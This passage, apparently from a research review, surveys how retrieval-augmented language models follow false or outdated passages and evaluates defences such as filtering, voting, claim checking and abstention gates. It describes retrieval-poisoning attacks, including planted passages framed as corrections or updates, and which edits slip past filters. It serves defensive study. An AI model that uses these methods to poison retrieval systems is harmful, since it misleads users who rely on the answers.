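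Missing evidence should produce a different curve. Correctness should hold up while one readable statement of the answer remains, then drop sharply once that statement is lost. How often invented answers replace the correct ones depends on the model and the prompt. Setiawan's small models were instructed to abstain and almost always did. Invented answers should also vary more than copied ones, and they will not be traceable to any passage.

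Missing text should therefore do less harm than false text at the same level of damage. Shah's fact-checking test supports this, since deleting the most relevant sentences lowered accuracy less than half as much as falsifying them did. Models may also invent answers most often at intermediate damage, when the remaining text still looks as if it should contain the answer, but no experiment described here tests that directly.

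The SQuAD-style moon passage from earlier would make a good test case. If a program blanks out all three mentions of 1972, the only year left is 1969, in the phrase "three years after the first landing in 1969". A model can still work out 1972 from that phrase, or abstain if it is cautious. Answering "1969" would be a copying error like "1534", while "1975" would be invented. Searching the prompt for each wrong answer would show which kind of error becomes more common as more text is removed.

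## Why models follow false passages, and whether newer models resist

A model may have learned in training that people last walked on the Moon in December 1972, then be given a passage that puts the date at December 1976. Which date it answers with depends on how strongly its training supports 1972, how strongly the prompt supports 1976, and the prompt's instructions for handling a conflict between the two.

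Following the passage is usually the right choice. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed, in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. Each case has two short documents in the same format, one with the current answer and one with the old answer. Given the current documents, six open models each got at least 86 of the 87 medical questions right, including almost all the ones they had missed from memory. Given the old documents, models got many questions wrong that they had answered correctly from memory.

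### What tips the balance

The effect of the instruction is the best established, because experimenters have varied the instruction while keeping the questions and documents the same. Ahmed and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B the old medical documents under two headings. One gave only the year of the document, and the other also called it "most current". Half the prompts told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. The table gives each model's fooled rate on the questions it had answered correctly without a document (51 questions for Qwen and 53 for Llama).

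| Heading | Told to follow the document? | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year only | No | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" | No | 61% | 34% |
| Year only | Yes | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" | Yes | 76% | 66% |

About a third of the correct answers changed even when nothing in the prompt encouraged the model to trust the document. With the plain heading, the instruction made another 19 answers wrong for each model and corrected none. Without the instruction, the false label "most current" had a large effect on Qwen but not on Llama.

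In MisleadQA, by contrast, a context-only instruction made models slightly less likely to adopt false passages. But that instruction also told models to abstain if the evidence conflicted, so it differs from an instruction to prefer the document.

Increasing the amount of false evidence also makes models more likely to give the false answer. Lou and colleagues increased the evidence for the planted answer on NQ-Swap, the set of Natural Questions passages with swapped answers. As the evidence rose from 1 to 8 on their scale, Llama 3.1 8B gave the passage's answer on 74% of questions, up from 49%, and answered from memory on 17%, down from 34%.

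The user's wording can also lead a model to a wrong answer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) compared neutral health questions with versions that assumed the wrong answer, such as "My doctor told me that…" followed by a false claim. Without any document, the slanted wording lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on general health questions from 88.9% to 66.7%. With a harmful document in the prompt, it lowered accuracy less, from 37.7% to 32.6%.

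The evidence that a model's confidence in its own answer helps it resist false passages is mostly correlational. ClashEval found that models followed passages less often when they were surer of their closed-book answers. Similarly, when Lou and colleagues sorted NQ-Swap questions by difficulty, Llama 3.1 8B kept its remembered answer on 43% of the easy questions and 12% of the hard ones. But hard questions may differ from easy ones in other ways, and neither study changed a model's confidence directly. Jeripity Venkata's experiment came closer by having the model state its answer in an earlier turn, which made it more resistant. However, this also added the true answer to the prompt as evidence.

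A comparison in the health study suggests that how well known a fact is may also matter. The study has 27 questions about general remedies, such as duct tape for warts, and 22 about COVID-19 treatments. Each model answered with no document or with one. The next table shows accuracy on neutrally worded questions. The "harmful" documents are real web pages and news articles that human assessors had judged wrong. A language model wrote the "strongest false" documents to argue for the wrong answer.

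| Model | General: no document | Harmful | Strongest false | COVID-19: no document | Harmful | Strongest false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 43.4% | 2.6% | 86.3% | 80.2% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 37.7% | 4.4% | 86.3% | 70.3% | 19.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 36.0% | 0.9% | 86.3% | 66.2% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6% | 38.3% | 0.4% | 90.8% | 57.9% | 19.2% |

Every model resisted harmful documents better on COVID-19 than on general health. GPT-5's closed-book accuracy was about the same on both subjects, so it can't explain why a harmful document lowered the model's accuracy by 38 percentage points on general health and only 6 on COVID-19.

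Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers paid special attention to COVID-19 misinformation in post-training, the stage in which they reward a trained model for good answers. That is plausible, but people also wrote far more about COVID-19 than about duct tape, so the difference could come from the original training text. The two sets of documents also came from different collections. The study's hundreds of documents concern only 49 questions, but its published intervals appear to treat each document as independent, which would make them too narrow.

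The evidence linking training rewards to this weakness is still only correlational. A model could plausibly become too deferential if its developer rewarded answers that stick to the supplied documents, because the reward would rarely depend on whether those documents were true. Ahmed and colleagues compared models before and after instruction training, but the result changed with the choice of questions, and they draw no conclusion about whether post-training creates the weakness.

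### Looking for the competition inside the model

A language model processes its prompt through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a vector of numbers for every token. Researchers can read or change these vectors. Ahmed and colleagues tried several methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from the vectors. The paper's probe used the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to write, to predict whether the model's answer without a document would be the current one or the old one. On medical questions, it ranked a random "current" case above a random "old" one 63% of the time for Qwen and 67% for Llama, where chance is 50%. A classifier given only the text scored 41% and 55%. On legal questions, the probe for Qwen did worse than the text classifier. So the vectors retain some trace of the remembered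 answer, but it is faint, and these samples had at most 81 questions.

Another method, the logit lens, converts the vectors at each layer into a preference between the two answers. Adding the old document barely moved this preference in the first half of Qwen's layers, then shifted it strongly towards the old answer in the second half. Llama showed a similar pattern. The instruction to follow the document more than doubled the fooled rate in both models, but this late shift changed in size by only 5% in Llama and 16% in Qwen, so the measurement mostly fails to capture the instruction's effect.

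Patching copies vectors from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes. Where the old document had overturned the model's answer, the researchers replaced the vectors at the last prompt token with those from a run without the document. Qwen then preferred the current answer in 1 of 39 cases, and Llama in 2 of 37. With vectors from an unrelated question, Qwen did so in no cases and Llama in 1.

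Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to push it towards one kind of answer. Ahmed and colleagues computed a vector that pointed from outdated statements towards current ones. On questions held back for testing, it corrected at most 2 of 14 medical answers and 1 of 14 legal ones in Qwen, no better than random vectors of the same length.

Lou and colleagues had more success with a vector that represents something else. They ran each question with and without a false passage and took the difference between the average vectors at the last token of the prompt:

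*v = average(question alone) − average(false passage and question)*

They chose the layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions, leaving out the final layer when it merely reflected the finished answer. They then changed the model's vector *h* at that layer and token:

*h′ = h + αv*

A positive *α* should push the model towards its memory, and a negative *α* towards the passage. The next table shows how often replies on NQ-Swap contained only the remembered answer, or only the passage's answer, before and after steering towards that answer.

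| Model | Memory's answer | Steered to memory | Passage's answer | Steered to passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% | 56.8% | 49.4% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 54.6% | 36.7% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8% | 80.9% | 52.6% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2% | 59.0% | 45.8% | 60.2% |

Vectors from a random-split control changed these rates by less than two points. Because the researchers intervened on the model itself, the result shows that this direction can cause a model to switch sources, which a probe can't show. The effect also carried over from NQ-Swap to other sets of false passages, though unevenly. Steering Llama toward memory raised the share of remembered answers from 16% to 84% on one dataset, but only from 36% to 39% on another.

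Much of the vector seems to represent using a passage at all, and it doesn't separate true passages from false ones. Lou and colleagues also computed the vector from true or irrelevant passages, and these versions had most of the original's effect. On one dataset, the original vector raised the share of remembered answers from 15.9% to 86.5%, while the other versions raised it to 73% or 74%.

Their tests on more practical tasks gave similar results. Steering towards the passage raised Llama's score on RGB from 62% to 82%. RGB's documents are deliberately false and models are scored on following them, so the same change would count as worse performance in a test of resistance.

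It is unclear why one steering experiment worked and the other failed. The studies used different vectors, layers and questions, and the patching and steering tests by Ahmed and colleagues covered only answers the document had already overturned. The training text may also offer a simpler explanation. When a program swaps the answer in a Natural Questions passage, the model has usually learned the true answer and is unlikely to have learned the substitute. Old medical advice was once true, so the training text supports both the old and new answers, and pushing a model towards its memory wouldn't settle which to give.

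### Whether a model can tell that a passage is wrong

A model that follows a false passage may have missed the conflict, or it may have detected the conflict and followed the passage anyway. Ahmed and colleagues asked the same two small models to label each medical document as current, superseded or uncertain. Qwen labelled 86 of the 87 current documents "current" and 76 of the 87 old ones "uncertain". Llama labelled every old document "superseded", but it also gave that label to 39 of the current ones.

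These labels had little influence on the answers. When a separate prompt told the models to follow the document, Qwen failed on 36 of the 49 questions whose document it had called uncertain, and Llama failed on 35 of the 53 whose document it had called superseded. The instruction partly explains these failures, but a system that flags a document as doubtful may still answer from it.

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models use dates to judge if a document still applies. For example, a document about the deference that American courts owed to federal agencies would be right for a question asked in 2023 but wrong for one asked in 2025, because the Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024. The experiment used 50 such reversals and showed models the same old document with a question date before or after the change. Given only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the current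 one in 6 of 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. With an added statement of when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50. Llama switched in 47 or 50, depending on whether the statement was a sentence or a small table. The 7B and 8B versions improved much less.

The larger models can evidently apply an expiry date when given one. When given only dates, a model must rely on its training data to determine when the advice changed, and some changes may have come after its training ended. The low scores therefore reflect both a failure to use the date and a lack of knowledge.

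Patching supports the first half of this account. The researchers swapped the vectors at the question's date between the "before" and "after" prompts, using up to 20 cases per model in which the answer already depended on the date. This shifted the model's preference almost exactly as much as changing the date in the text did. Swapping the vectors around the document's date, which was identical in both prompts, had almost no effect. Some of the components that carried this information to the answer also helped the model with ordinary date comparisons and with checking whether a number was above a threshold. The models thus appear to use a general ability to compare rather than a special mechanism for spotting outdated text.

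Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, had the model write out any conflict between the passage and its own answer. Their five-step prompt has the model state the passage's answer, state its own, compare the two, identify the claim behind any conflict and judge it against established knowledge, and then decide. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,250 questions drawn equally from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and FEVER, each with a corrupted passage. The middle column in this table is for a simpler prompt that tells the model to use the passage unless it conflicts with established facts.

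| Corruption | Ordinary prompt | Told to override conflicts | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | 58.4% | 79.3% | 88.0% |
| Contradiction | 56.0% | 75.4% | 83.2% |
| Shifted date | 68.8% | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Distracting evidence | 68.8% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| Average | 63.0% | 73.5% | 78.1% |

Warning the model that the passage might be wrong was alone enough to produce most of the gain. Both prompts helped with swapped names and contradictions, but neither made a clear difference with shifted dates. The five-step prompt also lowered accuracy on clean passages from 84.9% to 67.2%, which suggests that it made the model less likely to rely on passages in general, as well as better at detecting false ones.

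The average of 78.1% is also far above the model's closed-book accuracy of 44.7%, so memory alone can't explain it. Chen and colleagues think many corrupted passages still contained enough true evidence to recover the answer. A harsher test used 500 TruthfulQA questions, each with a common misconception as the only passage. Gemini got 15.0% right with the ordinary prompt and 62.0% with the five steps. The researchers didn't test the same questions without a passage, so it isn't clear how many of the errors the misconceptions caused.

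Written reasoning doesn't always reveal how a model chose its answer. Chen and colleagues inserted a sentence into the reasoning stating that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the passage. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, so its answers depended on the text before them, though the inserted sentence was partly a command. The same insertion changed accuracy by no more than about 7% in relative terms for Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, even though the five steps had raised their scores by 2 to 5 points. A Claude model's written account of a conflict may therefore have little to do with how it reached the answer.

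### Whether stronger models resist

A model's size alone does little to protect it from false passages. The next table gives each model's fooled rate from Ahmed and colleagues when it received one outdated document, and the number of questions it had first answered correctly. The four open models were told to follow the document.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
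| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% (of 51) | 62% (of 55) | 35% (of 48) | 54% (of 37) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% (of 55) | 61% (of 54) | 25% (of 48) | 41% (of 39) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% (of 56) | 20% (of 60) | 29% (of 38) | 42% (of 48) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% (of 64) | 35% (of 75) | 17% (of 42) | 41% (of 51) |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% (of 83) | 26% (of 46) | 11% (of 18) | 13% (of 15) |

In both open families, the larger model did worse on medicine and better on software. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in every field correctly, but an outdated document misled it in 74 of 83 medical cases. It was misled in only 12 of 46 legal cases, 2 of 18 software cases and 2 of 15 policy cases. The samples outside medicine are small, and the true software rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 33%. The medical result is much firmer, but Ahmed and colleagues don't say which instruction GPT-5.5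 received, and the instruction's wording made a large difference for the smaller models.

The gap between medicine and software appears in every row, and nobody has explained it. Software documentation often marks a function as obsolete and names its replacement, which may explain the gap. If the training text contained such notices, the model would have learned when a fact stopped being current along with the fact itself, and the date experiment shows how much that helps. Changes in medical guidance may be marked less clearly.

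The health study found similar results for GPT-5. With the strongest false documents on general remedies, it did about as badly as Llama 3 8B, a far smaller model. It did better than Llama only on COVID-19, where all the models were less easily misled, getting 31.1% right against Llama's 19.2%.

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compares four cheaper models with four frontier models on 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. An attacker adds one false passage to the collection, and the search step returns five passages. The table shows the attack success rate for three kinds of false passage, averaged over the three datasets.

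| Model | States the false answer | Calls the true answer a mistake | Calls the true answer out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cheaper models, average | 54.7% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.0% | 52.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.7% | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 39.7% | 78.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43.3% | 52.3% | 51.7% |

The frontier models were harder to mislead on average, but newer models were not reliably more resistant than older ones. GPT-5.2 was easier to mislead than GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with all three kinds of passage. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the passages' success rate in misleading the model fell by 30 points when they called the true answer a mistake, but by only 6 when they called it out of date.

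These rates come from substring matching, which probably overstates the harm for models that tend to discuss their sources. The matching is less likely to explain why GPT-5.5's results varied so much with the kind of passage.

A low attack success rate can be misleading, because a model can achieve it by abstaining. When Cui and Liu (2026) ran five attacks on Natural Questions in *Needle-in-RAG*, GPT-5-mini repeated the planted answer in only 3% to 6% of cases, compared with 48% to 57% for GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-5-mini abstained in 93% to 97% of cases, and all other replies, including any correct ones, made up at most 1.4%. The breakdown covers only attacked prompts, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5-mini would have abstained as often with true passages.

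In the tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, the same model gave the planted answer on 50% to 84% of Natural Questions items, depending on the attack. Both studies included a version of PoisonedRAG, which succeeded on 50% of questions in these tests but only 3% to 6% in the other study. The gap most likely comes from different answering prompts, since instructions strongly affected abstention in Fasolino's experiment and in MisleadQA. A result showing that a model resists false passages is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

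GPT-5.5 is the newest model in these comparisons, and Ahmed and colleagues tested a version from April 2026, so the results are not error rates for the best models available in December 2026.

### Falsehoods a model can check, and updates it can't

These results may mean that better models increasingly reject falsehoods they can check against memory. GPT-5.5's improvement on passages that call the true answer a mistake fits this, as do GPT-5's results on COVID-19 and Claude Opus 4.6's lead in RAGStress, whose exam questions mostly concern settled facts.

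However, GPT-5.5 still gave the planted answer 41% of the time when a passage merely stated it, more often than GPT-4o did. Zhurekbay and colleagues kept questions that the system answered correctly with clean passages, so a model may not have known all the answers from memory and may have been unable to check some of the falsehoods.

The other reading is that even strong models can still be misled when the passage could be newer than their training. Knowing the true answer lets a model reject a claim that it was never true, but not a claim that it has since changed. Zhurekbay and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why "out of date" passages succeeded 79% of the time against GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues' results for shifted dates are consistent with it, because a wrong date is often as believable as the right one.

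The medical cases fit this reading less well than they seem to. Medical advice changes often, so a model has a reason to accept a document that disagrees with its memory. But GPT-5.5 had given the current answer in all 83 cases, and the test documents showed the years of older sources. Unless the prompt told it to follow the documents regardless, it had most of the information it needed to reject them. Some of the weakness therefore comes from how models use dates they can see, and better reasoning could reduce it.

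The second reading is better supported, mainly because GPT-5.5 performed so differently on the same questions when given two kinds of false passage, but it still needs a direct test. Researchers could take Natural Questions items that a model reliably answers closed-book and divide them into questions about facts that can change, such as who holds an office, and facts that can't, such as who wrote a novel. If the second reading is right, stronger models should improve mainly on the facts that can't change.

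The moon question belongs to both groups. A model trained in 2026 could reject "December 1976" from memory, but it couldn't use memory to check a report of a 2028 landing.

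## Reducing the harm, and what it costs when passages are true

A RAG system can guard against corrupted passages at four points between the search and the answer. It can remove suspicious passages, compare the remaining ones with each other, decide whether to use them at all, and decide whether to answer. Each of these steps sometimes throws away true information, so we have to judge a defence on clean passages as well as corrupted ones. Tran and colleagues also cover methods that trace a wrong answer back to the document behind it, but those mainly help repair the collection afterwards.

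### Filtering out suspicious passages

A planted passage often has to resemble the question closely for the search to find it, and it may read unnaturally as a result. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, built a filter called RAGuard that looks for both signs. It is unrelated to the dataset of Reddit posts that has the same name. The filter works as follows:

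1. The search returns 15 passages instead of the usual five, to bring in more clean ones.
2. A program splits each passage in half and uses GPT-2, a small language model, to measure how unexpected the words in each half are.
3. The program removes a passage if either half is unusually unexpected, if the two halves differ unusually much, or if the passage is unusually similar to the question.
4. The language model answers from the five best passages that remain.

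"Unusual" here means more extreme than about 97.5% of a random sample of 1,000 texts from the collection.

Cheng and colleagues tested the filter with GPT-3.5 on 100 Natural Questions items, planting five false passages for each. The filter removed 96% of the planted passages, and accuracy rose from 0% to 99.9%. With no attack, it removed 4.3% of the clean passages, and accuracy was 100%. In the same experiment, TrustRAG, the defence that Dahal and Xiong tested, removed 20.5% of the clean passages when there was no attack, and accuracy was only 74.2%.

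RAGuard weakens when an attacker plants more than seven passages per question. It still detects about the same share of them, but most questions have at most five relevant clean passages in the collection. Once planted passages fill most of the search results, removing them leaves too little true evidence for an answer.

The paper describes setting the filter's similarity limit from randomly chosen texts. The passages at the top of a search are among the most similar to the question in a collection of 2.7 million, so that limit would remove nearly all of them. The low removal rate suggests that the experiment used some other limit. A system builder could avoid the problem by setting the limit from passages retrieved for ordinary questions. Cheng and colleagues also prove a minimum accuracy for the defended system, but with five passages that minimum is never more than about 3%.

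The filter also checks for signs of an attack, not for false statements. If someone changes 1972 to 1976 in a genuine Wikipedia passage, the text reads as smoothly as before and is no more similar to the question, so RAGuard would probably let it through. It would probably also let through honest mistakes and outdated pages.

### Comparing passages with one another

If most sources are right, a false passage should disagree with the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, use this idea in a defence called RobustRAG. The model answers the question from each passage separately, or from small groups of passages, so a false passage can affect only one of these answers. If the model finds nothing relevant, it says "I don't know". A program then combines the answers.

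The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote. Suppose the system retrieves five passages for the moon question and the model reads each one correctly.

| Passages giving 1972 | Passages giving no date | Passages giving 1976 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1972 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1976 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1976 |

In the last row, the false date wins the vote although only two of the five passages are false. Voting works only if false passages are a minority of the passages that answer the question, not just of those in the prompt. It would also fail on the *Chicago Fire* prompt, where no genuine passage answered the question.

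The vote also guarantees that false text can't change the result if, counting only genuine passages, the leading answer is ahead of the runner-up by more votes than there are false passages. This holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works. In the first row, 1972 leads by three votes and there are two false passages, so the answer is safe. If the model had misread one genuine passage as saying 1969, the lead would be one vote, and two false passages naming 1969 could overturn it.

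Answers in free text rarely match word for word, so RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and keeps those that appear in enough answers. It then asks the model to answer using only those keywords. Xiang and colleagues mainly tested one false passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG was 71% accurate with clean passages, compared with 69% for an undefended system. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct under any attack of the assumed size. The remaining correct answers might also survive such an attack.

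Average accuracy doesn't fall on clean passages, but the model has to run once for each group and once more at the end. It also can't combine facts from different passages unless those passages are in the same group, which is a problem for datasets such as HotpotQA.

The results are unpredictable when at least half the passages are false. In *MIRAGE*, Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested RobustRAG on questions that need long answers, with half the passages corrupted. With GPT-4o-mini, its factuality score averaged 49.8 over four datasets, lower than the 53.9 of an undefended system. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 58.2, higher than the undefended system's 46.6.

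Newer methods compare passages in other ways but still work only if the number of false ones is limited. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) runs the question through a separate open model, first alone and then with each passage, and records how each passage changes the model's internal vector. It removes passages whose change is far from that of the majority. Its guarantee holds only if fewer than half the passages are false and the false ones produce clearly different changes from the true ones. The method keeps at most about half of the retrieved passages, so it can discard true evidence even from a clean set. *ReliabilityRAG* gives more weight to documents from reliable sources, which helps only if the builder knows which sources are reliable.

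### Checking claims and falling back on memory

Eletter and colleagues propose a defence, also called MIRAGE, that compares sentences instead of whole passages. It retrieves 20 passages and treats each sentence as a claim. A small language model checks pairs of claims from different passages and decides whether one supports or contradicts the other. The defence also searches for evidence against the highest-ranked claims, then removes claims until the remaining set is mostly consistent.

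A gate then checks the remaining claims. If few contradict each other and they come from enough different websites, the language model answers from those claims. Otherwise, the system discards the passages and the model answers from memory.

The table shows average factuality scores on the four long-answer datasets, which don't include SQuAD or Natural Questions. GPT-4o-mini made the corrupted passages by rewriting each clean one to add a factual error. The first number in each pair is for an undefended system and the second is for MIRAGE.

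| Model | No passages | Clean | Half corrupted | All corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.9 | 85.3 / 87.6 | 53.9 / 83.4 | 39.9 / 78.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.3 | 82.7 / 83.6 | 54.4 / 80.5 | 37.7 / 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6 | 70.6 / 76.4 | 41.7 / 71.9 | 25.1 / 70.3 |

With half the passages corrupted, MIRAGE scored higher than the same model without passages, so it must have kept some useful evidence. With all of them corrupted, the gate discarded the passages for every question and the model answered from memory. Its scores were slightly higher than those in the "no passages" column, probably because MIRAGE's fallback prompt also includes an instruction to avoid speculation.

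The gate also discarded the passages for 12.8% of questions when all the passages were clean. This didn't lower the average score, because these models had already learned a lot about the subjects. It would do more harm for questions about a company's private records, which the model has no useful memory of. Private records may also all come from one website, which the gate would count as a warning sign. But removing the requirement for several websites lowered GPT-4o-mini's score with fully corrupted passages from 78.0 to 57.3.

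Complete corruption was also easier to detect in this test than it might be in practice. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each passage separately, so the errors would rarely agree. In PoisonedRAG and in Lee and Kim's test, several passages support the same false answer. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that MIRAGE may treat coordinated falsehoods as trustworthy.

Any method that favors the majority claim can also reject a true update. After a new moon landing, for example, the system could reject the one report of it because nine older pages disagree. To avoid this, the system has to compare the documents' dates as well as their claims.

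### Deciding whether to use the passages at all

MIRAGE uses disagreement between passages to decide whether to ignore them. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model's confidence instead. It builds on earlier evidence that misleading text does most of its damage in a model's later layers. The system reads out a provisional answer after each layer in the second half of the model, and stops at the first one in which the model's confidence is above a threshold. If there is none, it uses the closed-book answer.

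To choose the threshold, they measure the harm that the passage does:

*harm = error with the passage − error without it*

The harm is negative when the passage helps. Different thresholds are tested on a set of example questions, and one is chosen that is very likely to keep the average harm below a limit set by the user.

A low average can hide serious harm from misleading passages. Suppose half the passages are misleading and raise the error rate by 20 percentage points, while the other half are helpful and lower it by 30. The average harm is −5 points, which meets any reasonable limit. Wynn and colleagues point out that their guarantee doesn't cover the misleading passages separately. It also assumes that future questions resemble the examples, so it would no longer hold if an attack changed the share of misleading passages.

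They tested the method on SQuAD 2.0 with T5-Large, an older and fairly small model. The system fell back on the closed-book answer for 3.0% of questions with misleading paragraphs and 0.9% of questions with helpful ones. In the misleading cases where it fell back, the closed-book answer was better 71% of the time. The fallback therefore does little harm when the paragraph is helpful, but early stopping has to handle the other 97% of misleading cases.

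The "misleading" paragraphs belonged to the dataset's unanswerable questions and contained no false statements, so the results don't show how well the method works on passages that state falsehoods. Because the dataset has no answers for those questions, Wynn and colleagues had GPT-5 write up to five acceptable answers for each, and their results depend on those answers.

### Why strengthening the passage helps and hurts

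*Don't Pick a Winner* argues that a system can't decide well between a passage and its memory without an estimate of how often its passages are right. The paper scores a correct answer as 1, a wrong answer as −1 and an abstention as 0. If *π* is the share of passages that are right, any fixed rule has an average score of

*S(π) = π · S(right passages) + (1 − π) · S(wrong passages)*

This is a straight line in *π*. A rule that relies on passages scores well when *π* is high and badly when it is low, while a rule that relies on memory may do the opposite. A fixed rule is best in every collection only if it is best with both right and wrong passages.

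The paper tests this with GRACE, a benchmark that gives a model the same question with right, missing, wrong or conflicting facts from Wikidata, a public database. One method it tests, AdaCAD, makes a model rely more on the supplied facts. It calculates the probability of each next word with and without those facts, then boosts the words that the facts make more likely. The boost grows with the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

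When the passages were correct, AdaCAD raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 55.7 to 66.8 on a scale where 100 means every answer is correct. But when they were wrong, it raised the share of wrong answers from 19.9% to 69.7% on 267 questions that the model could answer from memory. The share of correct answers stayed between 11% and 13%, so AdaCAD mainly turned abstentions into errors.

The two sets of probabilities differ whenever the supplied facts and the model's memory disagree, but the size of the difference doesn't show which is right. When the supplied facts were wrong, AdaCAD pushed the model towards them about as strongly whether or not the model had the right answer in memory. The average boost was 0.375 when it did and 0.367 when it didn't.

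The paper's own method has the model write notes on the subject from memory before answering. It does this six times, because facts the model has learned tend to recur across attempts, while guesses tend to vary. The model then gives one answer from the supplied facts and one from its notes. A small classifier estimates the chance that each answer is right and adjusts the estimate for *π*. The system gives the likelier answer if its chance of being right is above 50%, and otherwise abstains.

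The adjustment is easiest to follow with odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

*new odds = old odds × odds of π / odds of the training share*

The classifier was trained on data in which 25% of the passages were right, so the training odds are 1/3. Suppose it gives a passage's answer a 40% chance of being right, which is odds of 2/3. In a collection where 90% of passages are right (*π* = 0.9), the odds that a passage is right are 9, so the new odds for the answer are 2/3 × 9 ÷ 1/3 = 18, or a 95% chance, and the system would use it. In a collection where only 10% are right, the same calculation gives an 18% chance, and the system would use its memory or abstain.

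Writing notes raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's accuracy from 8.2% to 67.0% on questions that were paired with wrong facts but that it could answer from memory. When a quarter of the contexts were correct, the full method scored 45.3 with this model, against 29.4 for the best alternative. Its advantage disappeared as the share of correct contexts approached 100%, where following them works well.

The method depends on the model knowing the answers. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law, Qwen was wrong 60% of the time from memory, and the method scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for simply reading the text. The classifier also needs retraining for new kinds of documents. On ClashEval, it estimated an average 49% chance of being right for answers that were right 18% of the time. With Llama, the method scored −29.1 on ClashEval. That was 11 points better than simply reading the documents, but the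 method still gave many more wrong answers than right ones.

### Deciding whether to answer

A system can also abstain, either because the prompt tells the model to or because a separate program blocks the answer. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared the two methods using 50 questions of five kinds, ten of each. The program, or gate, gives each answer three scores from 0 to 1:

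- *A*, how well three separate attempts at the question agree;
- *P*, how similar the answer is after rewording the question;
- *C*, the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text.

It then calculates how poorly supported the answer is:

*S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3*

The gate blocks any answer with *S* above 0.55. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini. The right response to conflicting evidence was to abstain, so any answer counted as a hallucination.

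| Method | Answerable questions it got right | Conflicting-evidence questions it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Instruction | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Gate | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Both | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The gate let through most answers to the conflicting-evidence questions because the model consistently repeated one source. A planted falsehood could pass the same way. If a model copies "December 1976" from a passage every time, *A*, *P* and *C* are all 1 and *S* is 0, the best possible score.

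On these 50 questions, adding the gate to the instruction did not improve results for GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o. It helped only GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model that followed the instruction less well. The observed loss from the instruction was one answer in ten, but the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%.

Hintsanen also gave the models 100 TruthfulQA questions with no supporting text and counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one. By this count, the gate cut GPT-4o's hallucination rate from 100% to 1% by blocking 99 answers. If the model knew 74 of the 100 answers, as it did in Yigit-Sert's test, the gate blocked about 73 true answers and 26 false ones. Users would then be better off with the gate only if a false answer were at least about three times as bad as a missing true one.

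Scoring a defence by its hallucination rate alone favours systems that rarely answer. On ClashEval's unaltered documents, the abstaining method that did best overall in *Don't Pick a Winner* scored 53.9 points lower than the paper's own method.

### When a defence pays

We can estimate whether a defence is worth using from four quantities:

- *q*, the share of questions whose passages are corrupted;
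- *a*, the share of those questions on which the defence turns a false answer into an abstention;
- *l*, the share of clean questions on which it turns a correct answer into an abstention;
- *w*, how many lost correct answers we would accept to avoid one false answer.

The defence pays if the false answers it avoids outweigh the correct answers it loses:

*q · a · w > (1 − q) · l*

Solving for *q* gives the share of corrupted questions at which it breaks even:

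*q = l / (l + a · w)*

A hypothetical gate stops a false answer on 40% of corrupted questions and loses a correct answer on 4% of clean ones. If 20 questions in 1,000 have corrupted passages, it prevents 8 false answers and loses about 39 correct ones. That is worthwhile only if a false answer is at least about five times as bad as a lost correct answer. The share of corrupted passages at which the gate breaks even depends heavily on how much worse we judge a false answer to be.

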